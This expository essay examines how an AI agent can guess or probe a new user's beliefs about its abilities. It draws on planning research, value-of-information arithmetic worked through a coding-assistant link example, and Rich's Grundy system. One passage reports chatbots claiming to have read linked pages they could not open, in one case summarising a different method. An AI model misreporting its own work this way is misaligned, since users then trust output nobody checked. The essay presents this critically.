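# Testing what a new user expects of an AI agent, or acting on defaults

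## What a new user believes about an agent, and why the agent must guess

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person and chooses at least some of the steps itself. People who give it a task already have beliefs about what it can do, what it will do unasked, what it is trying to achieve, and where it tends to fail. These beliefs make up the *user's model of the agent*. They affect what the user asks for and how carefully the user checks the result, but the agent cannot observe them directly. It may have a record of a returning user, but it has none for a new user, so it has to guess what that person believes or find out.

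A programmer is using a coding assistant for the first time. It works only in text and cannot open web pages. She pastes in a script and a link to a library's documentation, and asks for the script to match the page. She may think the assistant will open the link. Or she may know that it can't, and have included the link to show which library she means, ready to paste the relevant passage if the assistant needs it. Her message is the same in both cases. If the assistant writes code from what it learned in training, she will either believe the code was checked against the current documentation or know that she still has to check it.

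*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) examines WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people held with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and could not browse, accept file uploads or run code. The researchers used language models to screen 11,429 conversations involving Python, then read the candidates themselves. They found 450 in which the user's prompt presupposed something the chatbot could not do. In 221 of those, the user seemed to expect it to read a link or reach some other online resource. Only 25.3% of the 221 contained an explicit correction such as "I cannot", though the researchers counted by matching phrases and probably missed some softer admissions. In some other conversations, the chatbot claimed to have read the page. One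 user who linked to a documentation page got back "key points" from it that described a different method.

These logs show what users' requests presuppose, which users may not believe. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people sometimes try an impossible request just to see what happens. The logs also don't show what share of new users think a text-only assistant can open links, because someone who thinks so but never has a link to paste leaves no record of that belief.

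The belief is also reasonable. Whether an agent can browse depends on the product and its settings, so two products built on the same language model can differ. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of the Python interpreter that OpenAI added to GPT-4 in 2023 as an option for paying subscribers and later switched on by default. A user who had assumed all along that the chatbot could run code became right because the product changed.

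### Three models

The clearest vocabulary for this comes from human-aware planning, a branch of AI in which a planning program accounts for what the people around it believe. Much of the work comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses $M^R$ for the robot's own model, meaning its actual abilities and goals, $M^R_h$ for the human's model of the robot, and $\widetilde{M}^R_h$ for the robot's estimate of that human model. "Robot" here includes software agents.

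For the coding assistant, $M^R$ contains the fact that it cannot open links. $M^R_h$ contains what the programmer believes about that, and $\widetilde{M}^R_h$ is the assistant's working assumption about her belief. The programmer can be wrong about what the assistant can do, and the assistant can separately be wrong about what she believes. Even when $M^R$ correctly includes the fact that the assistant cannot open links, the assistant will still mislead her if it wrongly assumes that she knows this.

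The planning literature does not always distinguish the human's model from the robot's estimate of it. In *Human-Aware Planning Revisited*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati use one symbol for both because the robot has access only to the estimate. This is reasonable for computing a plan, but with a new user it hides the difference between what she believes and what the agent assumes she believes, which is what a question or a test would reduce.

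Why should a good plan look wrong to anyone? In this framework a model lists the facts that can hold, the actions available (each with its preconditions, effects and cost), a starting state and a goal. The best plan is the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal, so "best" is always relative to a model. Write $C(\pi, M)$ for the cost of plan $\pi$ in model $M$, and $C^*_M$ for the lowest cost that any plan achieves there. Trouble arises when

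$$C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R} \quad\text{but}\quad C(\pi, M^R_h) > C^*_{M^R_h}.$$

The plan is optimal for the actual agent, but the human can think of one that would be better for the agent she imagines.

The group's standard example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which may topple if it drives without first tucking in the arm and lowering its torso. When asked to carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks the arm (which also lowers the torso), moves, and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know that it may topple sees the tuck as a pointless extra step. The coding assistant is in the same position when it asks the programmer to paste in the text of the page. This is the easiest way for it to produce a correct script, but the request seems unnecessary or lazy to someone who thinks it can open the link.

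The agent can either change its behaviour to fit what the person expects, which planners call being *explicable*, or change what the person expects. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, named the second approach *model reconciliation*. The agent corrects the person's model until the agent's plan is the best one in that model too. For the Fetch, it is enough to explain that the robot can move only with its arm tucked.

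That correction deliberately leaves out the torso, because the aim was the shortest explanation that would make this plan seem the best one to her. But what she learns later can undo it. If she learns that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, she will expect a separate crouching step, and the same plan will look wrong again. A longer explanation, which the researchers call *monotonic*, covers enough of the differences between her beliefs and the robot's actual workings that nothing she later learns about the robot can undo it. The coding assistant faces the same choice. If it says only "I can't open links", it settles today's request, but the user may still believe that it runs the code it writes.

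Some evidence suggests that people can use such corrections. In a study that Chakraborti and colleagues summarise, participants monitored a simulated search-and-rescue robot using a map that might differ from the robot's own. Given a complete set of corrections, they could tell when a plan was the best available, and they asked for fewer explanations when the robot stuck to plans they expected. Wrong beliefs about a map are easy to state and fix. Beliefs about what a language model can do are vaguer, and I would not assume that they are as easy to correct.

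The coding assistant cannot open the page, so it could change its behaviour to fit the programmer's expectations only by pretending. The chatbot replies that claimed to have read a link fit the user's model very well, but they fail the other condition that Chakraborti and colleagues place on an explicable plan, which is that the robot can actually execute it.

The 2017 paper assumes that the planner already has the human's model, though it acknowledges that in practice the planner would have to learn it. With a new user, that assumption is the first to fail.

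### What people expect and what they want

What a user expects of an agent is different from what she wants it to do. The programmer wants a script that works with the library as documented, whether or not she thinks the assistant can read the page she linked. If the assistant asks which version of the library she uses, her answer will help with the task, but it won't show whether she thinks the assistant has read the link, because she would give the same answer either way.

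A user can also want an agent's help without expecting it to work. *Behavior Latticing* (2026) describes a method for inferring people's motives from their behavior, and an agent that uses those inferences to propose actions. One participant said she would find the agent's actions helpful but doubted that it could carry them out, based on her past experience with such systems.

The word "expectation" can refer to what users want or to what they believe about an agent. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) uses it for what users want an answer to be like, and finds that language models are poor at guessing this. Users voiced 2.91 such expectations on average, and the strongest model covered only around 40% of them, even with far more guesses than that. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that agents can infer users' wishes from a request,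 but it does not measure how well agents guess what users believe about them.

A user's beliefs about the agent are also separate from their beliefs about the rest of the world. *BASIS* (2026) deals with requests based on false beliefs about the environment, such as when a programmer asks for a fix in one file but the bug is in another. Its exploratory study of conversations from the SWE-Chat dataset found a gap between what users asked for and what their goals required in 47% of interactions. An agent could close all of these gaps without changing what the user believes about the agent.

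The separation is not complete, because users' expectations affect what they request. A programmer who thinks the assistant can't run tests won't ask for tested code, even if she wants it. An agent that learns what she wants only from her requests will therefore underestimate it.

### What is different about a new user

A new user of an agent has usually used others. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot inside the Edge browser. None had used Copilot before, but all knew other conversational systems. They relied on their beliefs about earlier language models and web search, and had picked up their habits by trial and error, from friends and from social media. Nobody mentioned consulting the vendor's own material.

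Their beliefs also differed. Some wrote long prompts because they thought a more detailed prompt would produce a more detailed response, while others kept prompts short because they thought the system missed details in long ones. A sample of twenty people recruited through one university can't establish how common either view is, but it does show that people with similar backgrounds (an average age of 25, much the same products) can have different models of the agent.

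Some people carry over beliefs from things that are hardly comparable. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), on people who use language models for mental health support, one participant reasoned that since Google knows a lot, an AI should know everything on the subject. Another had formed an impression from newspaper articles. Users' beliefs also concern more than what an agent can do. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people thought aloud while using two agentic systems. The paper lists mismatched mental models as one of five barriers to using them, and ties that barrier to plans and limits that the user can't see and to long stretches in which the agent works alone.

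The agent starts with no observations of a new user. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) uses the term *second-order mental model* for a robot's belief about a human's mental model of the robot. One established way to build such a model is to track how the person's beliefs change as she watches the robot. Brooks and Szafir note that this requires knowing what she believed before she started watching, which the agent doesn't know for a new user.

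Records of how people do their own work don't supply this information either. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such records reveal a person's own abilities and goals, but generally not what she believes about the robot. Brooks and Szafir found that what people do around a robot, or say to it, gives some evidence of their model of it, though the evidence is noisy.

A new user also differs from others in that most of the relationship may still lie ahead. If the assistant learns in the first exchange that the programmer thinks it reads links, it can use that knowledge in every later task that involves a link, provided it retains it. But she may leave after one question, and then the assistant will have used the knowledge only once.

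### The choices open to the agent

A *mismatch* is a difference between what the user expects of the agent and what the agent can or will do. The user may expect too much or too little. For example, a programmer expects too little if she never asks the assistant to explain an error message because she wrongly thinks it can't.

A *default* is an assumption about a new user's model of the agent, based on users in general and made before anything is known about this one. Sreedharan and colleagues describe one way to get something like a default, which is to collect reactions from other people and assume that the newcomer resembles them. Where there are no such data, they fall back on a prototype, such as someone who knows none of the details of the task. In their formalism, such a person thinks every plan is feasible. On that view, someone who has never heard of the assistant's limits will expect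 the link to open.

*Repair* means correcting a mismatch after it appears. A *general notice* is a statement about the agent that every new user receives, whatever that user believes. A *probe* is anything the agent does to learn the user's model of it. Every probe is either a question or a *diagnostic action*, which is an action the agent chooses partly because the user's reaction will show what she expects.

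Five policies follow, and which of them serves best depends on what each costs and what trouble it prevents. Faced with the programmer's link, the coding assistant could do any of these:

- Act on the default and repair: it assumes she believes what most new users believe, answers on that basis, and corrects her if her reaction shows that the assumption was wrong.
- Ask: before it writes any code, it asks whether she was counting on it to open the page.
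- Tell everyone: it informs each new user at the outset that it cannot open links, much as a planner unsure of its audience can look for one explanation that works for every model the person might hold.
- Infer from behaviour: it looks for signs in what she writes anyway, such as a reference to "the second example on the page" with no example pasted in.
- Test by action: it fixes the part of the script that doesn't depend on the page, requests the section on the function she is using, and sees whether she sends the text or another link.

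## When a probe is worth its cost

A probe's value depends on how it changes what the agent does next. Suppose the coding assistant learns for certain that the programmer knows it can't open links. This saves her reading time if the assistant would otherwise have explained its limits at length, but gains her nothing if it was going to write the script from its training data without comment anyway.

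Decision theorists call this saving the *value of information*: the amount by which the expected loss falls when the agent can choose its action after learning something instead of before. Let $b$ stand for a belief that a new user may hold, $P(b)$ for the probability that she holds it, and $\ell(a,b)$ for the loss when the agent takes action $a$ with a user who believes $b$. Then

$$\text{VOI} = \min_a \sum_b P(b)\,\ell(a,b) \;-\; \sum_b P(b)\,\min_a \ell(a,b).$$

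The left-hand term is the lowest expected loss the agent can reach if it must take the same action whatever the user believes. The right-hand term is the expected loss when it picks the best action for each belief. The difference, the value of information, is never negative, because an agent that knows what the user believes can still take the action it would have taken without knowing. The formula leaves out the probe cost, so a probe is worthwhile only if the value of information is larger than that cost.

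### Uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask

Suppose the assistant can't write the script without the text of the page. It has to ask for the text whether or not she thinks it can open the link, and it would word the request the same way in both cases. Finding out what she believes would therefore have no value, even if the odds were fifty-fifty and the assistant were as uncertain as it could be. The two terms of the formula are equal when the same action is best under every belief.

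*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a framework for agents that offer help unprompted, includes the related condition that a question's pure information value can't be positive if the answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its later actions. The page-text case goes a little further, because the question is worthless even though the answer changes the assistant's beliefs.

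Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out the theory in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, 1984). He was reacting to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication to problems outside communications. Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities. Howard pointed out that if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either contains the same amount of information by that measure. A decision-maker also has to consider the consequences of each event.

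In Howard's worked example, a company bids for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's cost of doing the work is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. With no further information, the best bid is 5/4 and the expected profit is 27/96. Howard then imagined a clairvoyant who could reveal one of the unknowns before the company bids. Learning its own cost would raise the company's expected profit by 1/96, and learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96.

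The rival's possible bids span a range only twice as wide as the company's possible costs, but knowing the bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. A company that knows the rival's bid can win the contract by bidding just below it, or stay out when the price is too low. Knowing only its own cost helps the company avoid an unprofitable bid, but it still can't tell whether it will win. Howard also used the clairvoyant to show that no real study of the company's costs could be worth more than 1/96, because no study could do better than a perfect answer.

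In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, a language-model assistant that asks a question only when the expected improvement in the task outweighs the burden of asking. They compared it with a version that picked questions by how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about what the user wanted, and with another that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a set level. On ambiguous factual questions, both came close to REVOIR's accuracy, but with one language model they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a simulated kitchen, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied about as many preferences as an assistant that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions.

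The users in these tests were language models, each playing a person with a fixed intention. So the results show that many questions were unnecessary for the task, but not how real people would have reacted to them. The results also concern what users want rather than what they believe about the agent. The same arithmetic applies to beliefs, with one complication, discussed later, for questions that change them.

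### The link example in numbers

The programmer's link is simple enough to work through completely. The calculation needs five quantities, and it is easiest to think of the losses and costs as minutes of the user's time:

- $p$ is the share of new users who wrongly believe that the assistant can open links.
- $L$ is what a mistaken user loses on each task the mistake affects, for instance by relying on code that nobody checked against the documentation.
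- $r$ is the persistence, the probability that a mismatch present in one task is still there in the next.
- $t$ is the cost of a notice to each user who receives it.
- $q$ is the cost of a question to each user who has to answer it.

We assume for now that a notice always works, answers are always true, and each user keeps coming back with tasks that involve links.

If the assistant acts on the default that users know its limits and says nothing, a mistaken user loses $L$ on the first task. With probability $r$ she is still mistaken on the second, with probability $r^2$ on the third, and so on. Her expected total is $L + rL + r^2L + \dots = L/(1-r)$. Only a share $p$ of new users are mistaken, so the expected cost per new user is

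$$\text{default: } \frac{pL}{1-r}, \qquad \text{general notice: } t, \qquad \text{question, then notice if needed: } q + pt.$$

The general notice places a burden of $t$ on every user and corrects the mistake before it does harm. Asking the question first places a burden of $q$ on every user, but then only the mistaken users have to see the notice.

The table uses invented values of $p = 0.2$, $L = 10$ and $q = 1$, and varies the cost of the notice and the persistence. The conversation logs that O'Brien and colleagues studied can't be used to estimate the real value of $p$. The last column gives the value of information for a true answer.

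| Notice cost and persistence | Act on the default | Tell everyone | Ask, then tell if needed | Value of a true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t=1$, $r=0.5$ | 4 | **1** | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| $t=6$, $r=0.5$ | 4 | 6 | **2.2** | 2.8 |
| $t=6$, $r=0$ | **2** | 6 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

When a notice and a question are equally easy for users, it is better to give everyone the notice. Reading one sentence about links takes no more effort than answering a question about them, and the sentence tells the user what to expect.

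When the notice takes six minutes, perhaps because it is a short tutorial, telling everyone becomes the worst policy, because four in five users would sit through something they already know. Asking first spares them that and reduces the average time per user to 2.2 minutes.

When the notice costs 6 but no mistake lasts beyond the first task, acting on the default is the best option by a small margin. A mistaken user loses 10 only once. Asking would prevent that loss, but the saving is too small to justify questioning the other four users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulation. When users could correct an answer after receiving it, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the combined number of questions and corrections also fell. The opposite happened with the other methods they compared.

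Two thresholds follow from the formulas. Asking beats telling everyone when $q + pt < t$, which rearranges to

$$q < t(1-p).$$

The right-hand side is the notice time that asking saves the users who don't need the notice. Asking beats the default when $q + pt < pL/(1-r)$, or

$$q < p\left(\frac{L}{1-r} - t\right).$$

Here the right-hand side is what mistaken users gain from having the mistake corrected, minus what the notice costs them. A question has to pass both tests. With $t = 6$ and $r = 0.5$, the limits are 4.8 and 2.8, so the assistant should ask as long as the question costs less than 2.8. That is also the value of information in the table, because the value of a true answer is always the smaller of the two limits when the notice costs a mistaken user less than the mistake does.

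Whether asking beats the default depends heavily on how long mistakes about an agent persist, but if answers are true, a little persistence is enough. With $t = 6$, asking is better once $r$ exceeds about 0.09. On these numbers, the default is better only if mistakes disappear almost at once, and how fast they actually disappear has to be measured.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The same structure appeared in software design in the 1990s. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that he and his colleagues at Microsoft Research added to Outlook, the company's email software. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated how likely she was to want to schedule something because of it. It could then do nothing, ask whether she wanted help, or draft an appointment in her calendar.

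Horvitz assigned a utility to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. Write $A$ for acting, $\neg A$ for not acting, and $G$ or $\neg G$ for whether she has the goal in question. If $p_G$ is the probability that she has it, acting has expected utility $p_G\,u(A,G) + (1-p_G)\,u(A,\neg G)$, and not acting has a matching expression. Setting the two equal gives the probability above which the program should act:

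$$p^* = \frac{u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)}{[u(\neg A,\neg G) - u(A,\neg G)] + [u(A,G) - u(\neg A,G)]}.$$

$p^*$ is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want it, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of failing to act when she does. It rises when unwanted action becomes more annoying, for example because she is deep in other work, and falls when failing to act becomes more serious, for example because she is in a hurry.

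Besides acting or doing nothing, a program can ask. Horvitz expected a needless question to be less bad than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action to be less good than taking it immediately. If so, asking can be best when the probability that the user wants the action falls in a middle range. The program does nothing below a lower threshold, asks between it and an upper one, and acts above that. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

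The link example follows the same pattern if only $p$ varies. With $t = 6$ and $r = 0.5$, the expected loss is $20p$ for the default, $1 + 6p$ for asking, and 6 for telling everyone. The default is best while fewer than about 7% of users are mistaken, asking is best from there to about 83%, and telling everyone is best above that.

If the assistant couldn't ask, it would switch from the default to the notice at $p = 0.3$. A true answer is worth the most there, 4.2, because the default and the notice are equally good at that point. At $p = 0.5$, where the assistant is most uncertain about the user, the answer is worth only 3. An agent that asked whenever it was most uncertain would therefore not be asking when the answer is most useful.

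The peak value also shows when a question can never pay. Provided that the notice costs less than a mistaken user's total loss, asking is best for some value of $p$ only if

$$q < t\left(1 - \frac{t(1-r)}{L}\right).$$

If a notice costs 1, the right-hand side is 0.95, so a question that costs 1 is not the best choice for any share of mistaken users. The assistant should say nothing if fewer than 5% of users are mistaken, and otherwise give everyone the notice.

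LookOut's probability came from the text of the message in front of the user, while $p$ describes new users in general. But the coding assistant can also use evidence about an individual. If the programmer mentions "the second example on the page" without pasting it in, the probability that she thinks the assistant can see the page is well above $p$, and the assistant should use that higher probability instead. It might then tell her at once that it can't, without asking first.

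### When the answers are unreliable

So far we have assumed that every answer is true. Howard noted that his method also covers imperfect information, whether the source is incompetent or dishonest or the evidence is naturally noisy. A user may misread the question, for example, or wrongly claim to have known something all along.

Let $d$ be the share of mistaken users that the question detects, and $f$ the share of other users that it wrongly flags as mistaken. The assistant gives the notice to everyone it flags. The cost of asking is then

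$$q + t\,[\,pd + (1-p)f\,] + p(1-d)\frac{L}{1-r}.$$

The middle term is the cost of notices, including those sent to people who don't need them. The last term is the loss to mistaken users not identified by the question, who continue exactly as they would have under the default.

Suppose the question detects 60% of mistaken users and wrongly flags 20% of the others, with $p = 0.2$, $t = 6$ and $r = 0.5$ as before. Asking then costs $1 + 1.68 + 1.6 = 4.28$, more than the default's cost of 4. With true answers, asking cost 2.2. The value of the information has fallen from 2.8 to 0.72, which is less than the question's cost of 1. Asking would cost less than the default if the question detected more than 70% of mistaken users with the same rate of false alarms, or if it wrongly flagged less than about 14% of the others with the same rate of detection.

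False alarms can make the answer useless even if asking has no drawbacks. If the question flagged 35% of the users who were not mistaken, a flag would raise the assistant's estimate of the chance that a user is mistaken from 20% to 30%. At 30%, giving the notice and saying nothing are equally good, so the answer would not improve the outcome.

Errors also mean that a long-lasting mismatch, though a reason to do something, is not necessarily a reason to ask. Any persistence above 0.09 favoured asking when answers were true, but with the unreliable question, asking is the best policy only when $r$ lies between about 0.55 and 0.76. Below that range, acting on the default is best. Above it, the assistant should tell everyone, because each mistaken user whom the question misses carries the mistake through many tasks, and a general notice reaches everyone.

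The formula also applies to other kinds of evidence. Inference from what the user writes anyway requires nothing extra from her, so $q$ is zero. Suppose this inference detects only 30% of mistaken users but wrongly flags just 5% of the others. The average cost is then 3.4, lower than with the default or the unreliable question, although the question detects twice as many mistaken users. For a diagnostic action, the assistant can enter that action's own cost and error rates.

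An agent can also misestimate the inputs. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), language models estimated the probability of each possible answer and the benefit of knowing it, then asked only if the estimated benefit exceeded a fixed penalty per question. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash played a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, this rule scored 5.01, while the best alternative tested, whose settings had been tuned for the purpose, scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.20, the rule scored −0.96, lower than the 0 scored by an agent that never asked.

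With accurate estimates, the rule should do no worse on average than silence, because it can always choose silence. The score was most likely negative because the model overestimated what it would learn, and Dong and colleagues did find that its probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals. A coding assistant that guesses $p$, $d$ and $f$ for a new user could make the same error, which would matter most where questions are a heavy burden on the user.

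### What the calculation leaves out

The link example considers only one of a new user's many beliefs about an agent. Suppose 20% of users are wrong about each of three things: whether the assistant can open links, whether it runs the code it writes, and whether it remembers last week's conversation. The losses are the same as before, and a single notice costing 6 corrects all three mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, asking about all three and giving the notice to anyone who gets at least one wrong costs 5.9, while giving everyone the notice without asking costs 6. Asking has a much smaller advantage than it had with one belief, because three questions cost more than one and nearly half of all users now need the notice. But if the same 20% of users are wrong about all three, one question is enough to find them, and the cost falls back to 2.2.

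Valuing each answer separately and adding up the results is also a mistake. In Howard's bidding example, a company's own cost and its rival's bid are independent unknowns. Learning the cost is worth 1/96 and learning the bid is worth 27/96, but learning both is worth 29/96. A company that knows both can bid just below its rival whenever that price covers its own cost, and stay out otherwise. If it knows only the rival's bid, it will sometimes win a contract at a loss. If it knows only its own cost, it will sometimes miss a profitable contract or bid lower than it needed to.

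Asking users about their beliefs can change those beliefs. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' framework, the user has an intention before the conversation starts, and the assistant's questions only reveal it. Beliefs about the agent are less stable, because a question like "Were you counting on me to open that link?" strongly hints that the assistant can't. If the question alone corrected half of the mistaken users whose answers don't reveal the mistake, the cost of the unreliable question would fall from 4.28 to 3.48, and asking would beat the default again. But if the question also convinced one in twenty of the users with correct beliefs that the assistant can open links, it would cancel that gain.

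The cost $q$ is the same for every question here, but real costs vary. Dong and colleagues make the same simplification and call it a first approximation. A fifth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first. Timing also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats asking in the middle of a task as a special case of Howard's problem and notes that, in decision-theoretic accounts, a question's value depends on when the agent asks it. An answer that arrives before the assistant has written any code can change the whole script, while the same answer afterwards may only add a warning. For LookOut, Horvitz measured how long people read a message before they turned to their calendar, and the program delayed its offers accordingly.

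A question can also take attention that the user needs elsewhere. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents working on several tasks for one person. If an agent can find the missing information itself, the person remains free to help with the other tasks, so the drawback of asking depends on what else is waiting for her. An assistant can look up a library version without asking, but it can learn what a new user believes about the assistant only from her words and actions.

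Finally, the term $L/(1-r)$ assumes that the programmer always comes back with another link, but some users leave. If she returns with probability $s$ after each such task, the persistence $r$ becomes $rs$, which lowers the expected loss from acting on the default. With true answers, $t = 6$ and $r = 0.5$, asking beats the default only if $s$ is above about 18%. If someone has a single question and will probably never return, the assistant should act on the default.

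But this correction makes sense only if she leaves for reasons unrelated to the mistake. If she gives up because the assistant's script didn't match the page she linked to, the formula counts her departure as the end of her losses, which favours the default. To avoid this, a designer would have to add to $L$ the value of all the help she will now go without, which may be much larger than the ten minutes she lost on the script.

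## The case for acting on a default and repairing mistakes

A programmer who has one question and may never come back gains little from an assistant that first finds out what she believes about it. In *Users are individuals* (1983), the computer scientist Elaine Rich argued that people don't want to answer a long series of questions before using any software, especially if they will use it only a few times. She proposed that a system should start from its best guess about the user, let the user begin work, and improve the guess along the way. Most of the effort then goes to frequent users, for whom it is worthwhile.

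The policy rests on four premises: most new users resemble earlier ones, a wrong guess usually becomes apparent, repairing it takes little effort, and testing what new users expect burdens all of them to help a few.

New users resemble earlier ones partly because they learn about agents from the same few places. Seymour and colleagues watched newcomers to Copilot carry over beliefs from web search and earlier chatbots. Users' mistakes also recur. Almost half of the 450 impossible requests that O'Brien and colleagues found relied on a link or some other online resource, so a designer who prepares for that one mistake has prepared for a good part of what goes wrong.

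If the guess is wrong, the user's next message may reveal the mistake. A programmer who thinks the assistant has read the page she linked to might ask why it ignored the second example. The assistant can then correct the misunderstanding in one sentence, such as "I can't open links, so please paste that section", and she loses a few minutes.

Asking, by contrast, takes time from people who had nothing to correct. If only 5 of every 100 new users think the assistant can open links, asking all 100 a one-minute question takes 100 minutes in total. On the earlier figures with $r = 0.5$, the five would lose the same amount of time between them if the assistant said nothing.

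Another argument, possibly the best, is practical. The programmer has beliefs about links, running code, memory, private files, what the assistant will change without permission, and much else. The assistant can ask about one or two of these and has to rely on defaults for the rest, so even a designer who likes questions needs good defaults.

### What a repair costs the user

The evidence is mixed on whether mistakes are easy to repair. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT logs of 36 undergraduates. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of heavier use the following week, well ahead of any kind of completed task. The researchers suggest that users value seeing an error acknowledged and corrected, beyond getting the correct answer.

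But students who had to revise their prompts, or who expressed frustration, used ChatGPT less the following week. So did students it had told about its limits, such as being unable to browse. This is awkward for the default policy, which relies on telling the programmer about a similar limit ("I can't open links") to repair the mistake.

These are correlations, and students who argue with a chatbot a lot will receive more apologies. In a separate analysis of how long students kept using ChatGPT, apologies were not a significant predictor, and stated limits were associated with a lower risk of stopping. The amount of use is also a poor measure of how much trouble a repair causes the user, since a chatbot that pretended to have read the page and apologised when caught might still be used a lot.

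Some of the work a mistake causes doesn't appear in the logs. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students, all but one of whom used language models. They describe a cycle in which a failure alerts the user to a risk, and the user takes some precaution, such as checking output or rewording prompts, then finds a reason to carry on until the next failure. If one bad script leads the programmer to check everything the assistant writes, the repair takes far more effort than the sentence that explained the problem. Some of that checking would be sensible anyway, so the default isn't responsible for all of it.

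### How to build a default

The simplest default is to make the same assumption about every new user. An agent can then refine it with assumptions about groups of users, and refine those with what a particular user does. Rich built an early system that worked this way, Grundy, and described it in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* (1979). Grundy suggested novels, so it modelled readers' tastes rather than their beliefs about the program, but the same method can also model those beliefs.

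When Grundy had no information about a reader, it used a profile called ANY-PERSON. The profile put almost every characteristic near the middle of its scale and gave each value a low confidence rating, so that any specific information could replace it. Rich intended the profile both as an average and as a lower limit on what a reader would tolerate, to keep Grundy from offending a stranger.

A coding assistant's default can favor the safer mistake in the same way. In the earlier example, an assistant that couldn't ask would switch to the general notice once 30% of users were mistaken. Just above that point, it would treat every user as mistaken even though nearly 70% were right.

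Grundy then used *stereotypes*, clusters of characteristics that tend to occur together in a group of people. Each predicted characteristic had a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000. Events that Rich called *triggers* activated the stereotypes. The name "John" activated the stereotype for men, and in another system, early use of an advanced command might activate one for experts. When stereotypes disagreed on a numerical scale, Grundy averaged their values, weighted by confidence.

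The coding assistant could use separate priors for professional programmers and beginners. Suppose half of new users belong to each group, and 5% of the professionals and 35% of the beginners think it can open links. Overall, 20% are mistaken, as in the earlier example, where users lost an average of 2.2 minutes each when the assistant asked everyone. If it asks beginners and says nothing to professionals, the average falls to 2.05 minutes. This small gain would shrink if the assistant sometimes mistook one group for the other.

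The first exchanges can then move the estimate for an individual. Say a beginner pastes in the relevant passage along with the link. If 60% of the beginners who know the limit do this, but only 5% of those who don't, the chance that she is mistaken is

$$\frac{0.35 \times 0.05}{0.35 \times 0.05 + 0.65 \times 0.60} \approx 0.04.$$

That is below the 7% at which asking begins to pay, so the assistant should get on with the script.

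Rich printed a conversation that shows how Grundy repaired a mistake. A user had described himself as Jewish, among other things, and Grundy inferred that he was politically liberal and interested in religious questions. It offered him a novel about a woman who almost becomes a nun. He wasn't interested, so Grundy asked about its reasons for choosing the book, and his fourth answer showed that he didn't care about the relationship of man to God. Four questions is a lot, but users had to answer them only after a suggestion failed, and each tested an assumption Grundy had used.

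In a test with 23 people, users said they might like 102 of the 141 books that Grundy chose with its user models (72%), and 54 of 114 books chosen at random (47%). This shows that the models helped, but not that group stereotypes beat a single default, because Rich didn't test books chosen for the single default, ANY-PERSON. Grundy also began by asking each new user for a few words of self-description, so it combined the default policy with the policy of asking.

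Even a well-supported stereotype can fail. Grundy inferred that ten of its users were interested in the conflict between art and science, and it was right about nine. The tenth matched three separate stereotypes that predicted the interest, but he said he definitely didn't have it.

Early guesses also have more influence than later ones because, as Rich noted, they help determine what happens next. If the coding assistant decides at the start that the programmer is an expert, it may give her terse answers that leave her fewer chances to show that the guess was wrong.

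The defaults themselves should change as evidence comes in. Grundy moved a stereotype's old value $v$ towards each new observation $x$ by the rule

$$v' = \frac{cv + x}{c+1},$$

where a larger constant $c$ means slower change. With $c = 9$, a stereotype that starts at 5 would still stand at about 2.4 after ten users whose true value is 1. A smaller $c$ would correct it sooner but would let a few unusual users distort it. Agents face a harder version of this choice, since an update that adds browsing can make a well-founded default wrong overnight.

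### How people do it

People mostly follow the same policy when they talk to strangers. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that two people can't begin to coordinate without assuming a vast amount of shared knowledge, which they then update from moment to moment.

Much of this assumed knowledge comes from group membership. In a 1981 chapter on how speakers refer to things, Clark and Marshall break the inference into two assumptions. A speaker, Ann, assumes that she and her listener, Bob, mutually know that they belong to the same community, and that everyone in that community knows the fact in question. If both are at Stanford, she can mention "the church" without saying which one. Either assumption can be uncertain. It may be unclear who belongs to a community, and Ann may be surer that an educated American can name the first president than that he knows where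 Colorado is relative to South Dakota.

The coding assistant can tell from the programmer's script that she knows Python, and can assume that Python programmers know what a library is. It has much less reason to assume she knows facts about the assistant itself, because there is no community whose members all know whether this product can open links.

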